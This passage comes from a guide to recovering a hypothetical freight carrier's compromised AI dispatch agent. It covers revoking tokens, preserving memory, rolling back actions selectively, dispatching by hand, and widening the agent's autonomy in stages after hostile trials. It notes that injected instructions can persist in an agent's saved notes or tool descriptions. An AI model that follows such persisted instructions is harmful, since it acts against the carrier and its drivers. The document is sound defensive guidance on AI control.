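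Revoking a token also has limits, because some systems accept a revoked token until it expires. Others check at each use whether the token is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares tokens that last about five minutes with live checks, which slow every call slightly. With only 135 actions a day, the carrier would barely notice the delay from live checks.

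Neither method recalls a request that has already reached another company. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout, the sender may not know whether an order went through. An employee should ask the supplier before cancelling or repeating the order.

Before restoring anything, the carrier should save copies of the agent's memory, settings and recent inputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that replacing the model may not end an incident, because hostile instructions can survive in saved notes or tool descriptions. It recommends rebuilding the notes and descriptions from a protected source, keeping backups out of ordinary agents' reach and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

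Reloading Friday's backup would be the quickest repair, but it would also erase two days of legitimate work, perhaps including a driver's new report of failing brakes. Restoring one value at a time is safer. Software can put the old value back if the record still contains what the agent wrote, but if someone has changed it since, an employee should decide whether to restore it. In experiments with files, databases and browsers, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand and what had changed afterwards.

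Reviewing all 270 actions at two minutes each would take nine hours. If the log shows that only 12 tasks used the hostile email or notes derived from it, employees can review those first.

Correcting an address in the software doesn't bring back a truck that has already left. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning how to undo an action's consequences as well as the command itself. For each kind of action, the carrier needs to know whom to call, what that person can still reverse and by when. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that very few systems could undo outside effects such as payments, so the carrier shouldn't assume that its vendor has solved this problem.

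### Dispatching by hand

Customers still expect deliveries while the agent is off. Every few hours, the carrier should export a list of open loads, dock times, truck locations and phone numbers, and store it where the agent can't change it. Dispatchers can then work from the list under their own accounts, or on paper if they no longer trust the dispatch software.

Staff who take over from the agent don't need to do everything it did. Parts orders can wait a day unless a truck needs them, and so can corrections to old maintenance entries, but new defects can't wait. That leaves about 20 bookings and 40 reroutes, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each. Reading 300 messages at a minute each would take another five. Two people could do this in a long day. They should deal first with trucks on the road, then with medicines and chilled food, then with the next morning's pickups, and they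 should use only carriers they already know.

A company that has relied on its agent for a year may no longer have two people who can do this. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends simulating an incident periodically. The carrier could switch the agent off for one afternoon every three months and time how long staff take to reach every driver.

The agent should stay off until the carrier has reproduced the incident in the sandbox, fixed the cause and added the attack to its regular tests. Even then, it should return with less freedom than before.

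### Widening autonomy in stages

The carrier should grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, because an agent that is good at rerouting may still be bad at choosing carriers. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes this for agents in general. Under its rules, an agent gains autonomy only with evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, and loses it automatically when quality drops.

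A possible schedule for the hypothetical carrier is:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest actions that employees carry out | It can read live records but has no way to change them |
| 2 | Act after approval of every call | 300 varied hostile trials without a harmful call, and 300 suggestions without a serious error |
| 3 | Act alone under low caps, with every action reviewed the same day | 300 approved calls without a serious error, and a successful recovery drill |
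| 4 | Act alone within the full limits, with the approval gates still in place | Another 300 clean calls, and a new round of hostile trials |

At the agent's usual rate, 300 bookings take 15 days and 300 parts orders take 20 days. The carrier should wait longer than that before counting them as clean, since a fraud may come to light only when a delivery fails or an invoice arrives. The period should also include a weekend, a month-end and preferably some bad weather. Even after 300 clean bookings, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%, or one bad booking every five days, so the caps at stage 3 need to be low.

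Live experience can't replace the hostile trials, because if one message in 1,000 is hostile, the agent will see only four or five in those 15 days. The trials can't replace live experience either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that evidence from a sandbox is specific to that environment. It also treats skill at analysis as separate from fitness to act alone, so an agent that ranks carriers well at stage 1 hasn't yet shown that it is fit for stage 3.

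Reducing an agent's autonomy should be much easier than increasing it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends three, five and then eight review periods before successive promotions, but immediate demotion after a critical error. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. A night dispatcher who sees something wrong shouldn't have to wait for a manager. The numbers of review periods are recommendations, not experimental results.

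If one harmful call takes effect, the carrier should return that kind of action to stage 1. A new model, tool or rule, or a changed tool description, should return the affected actions to stage 2 until the tests have passed again. Surapani and colleagues also list a changed tool description as a reason for new approval. If employees start correcting the agent more often, or too few are available to review its work, the action should drop back one stage. Clearing a safety defect and booking a new carrier should never go beyond stage 2.
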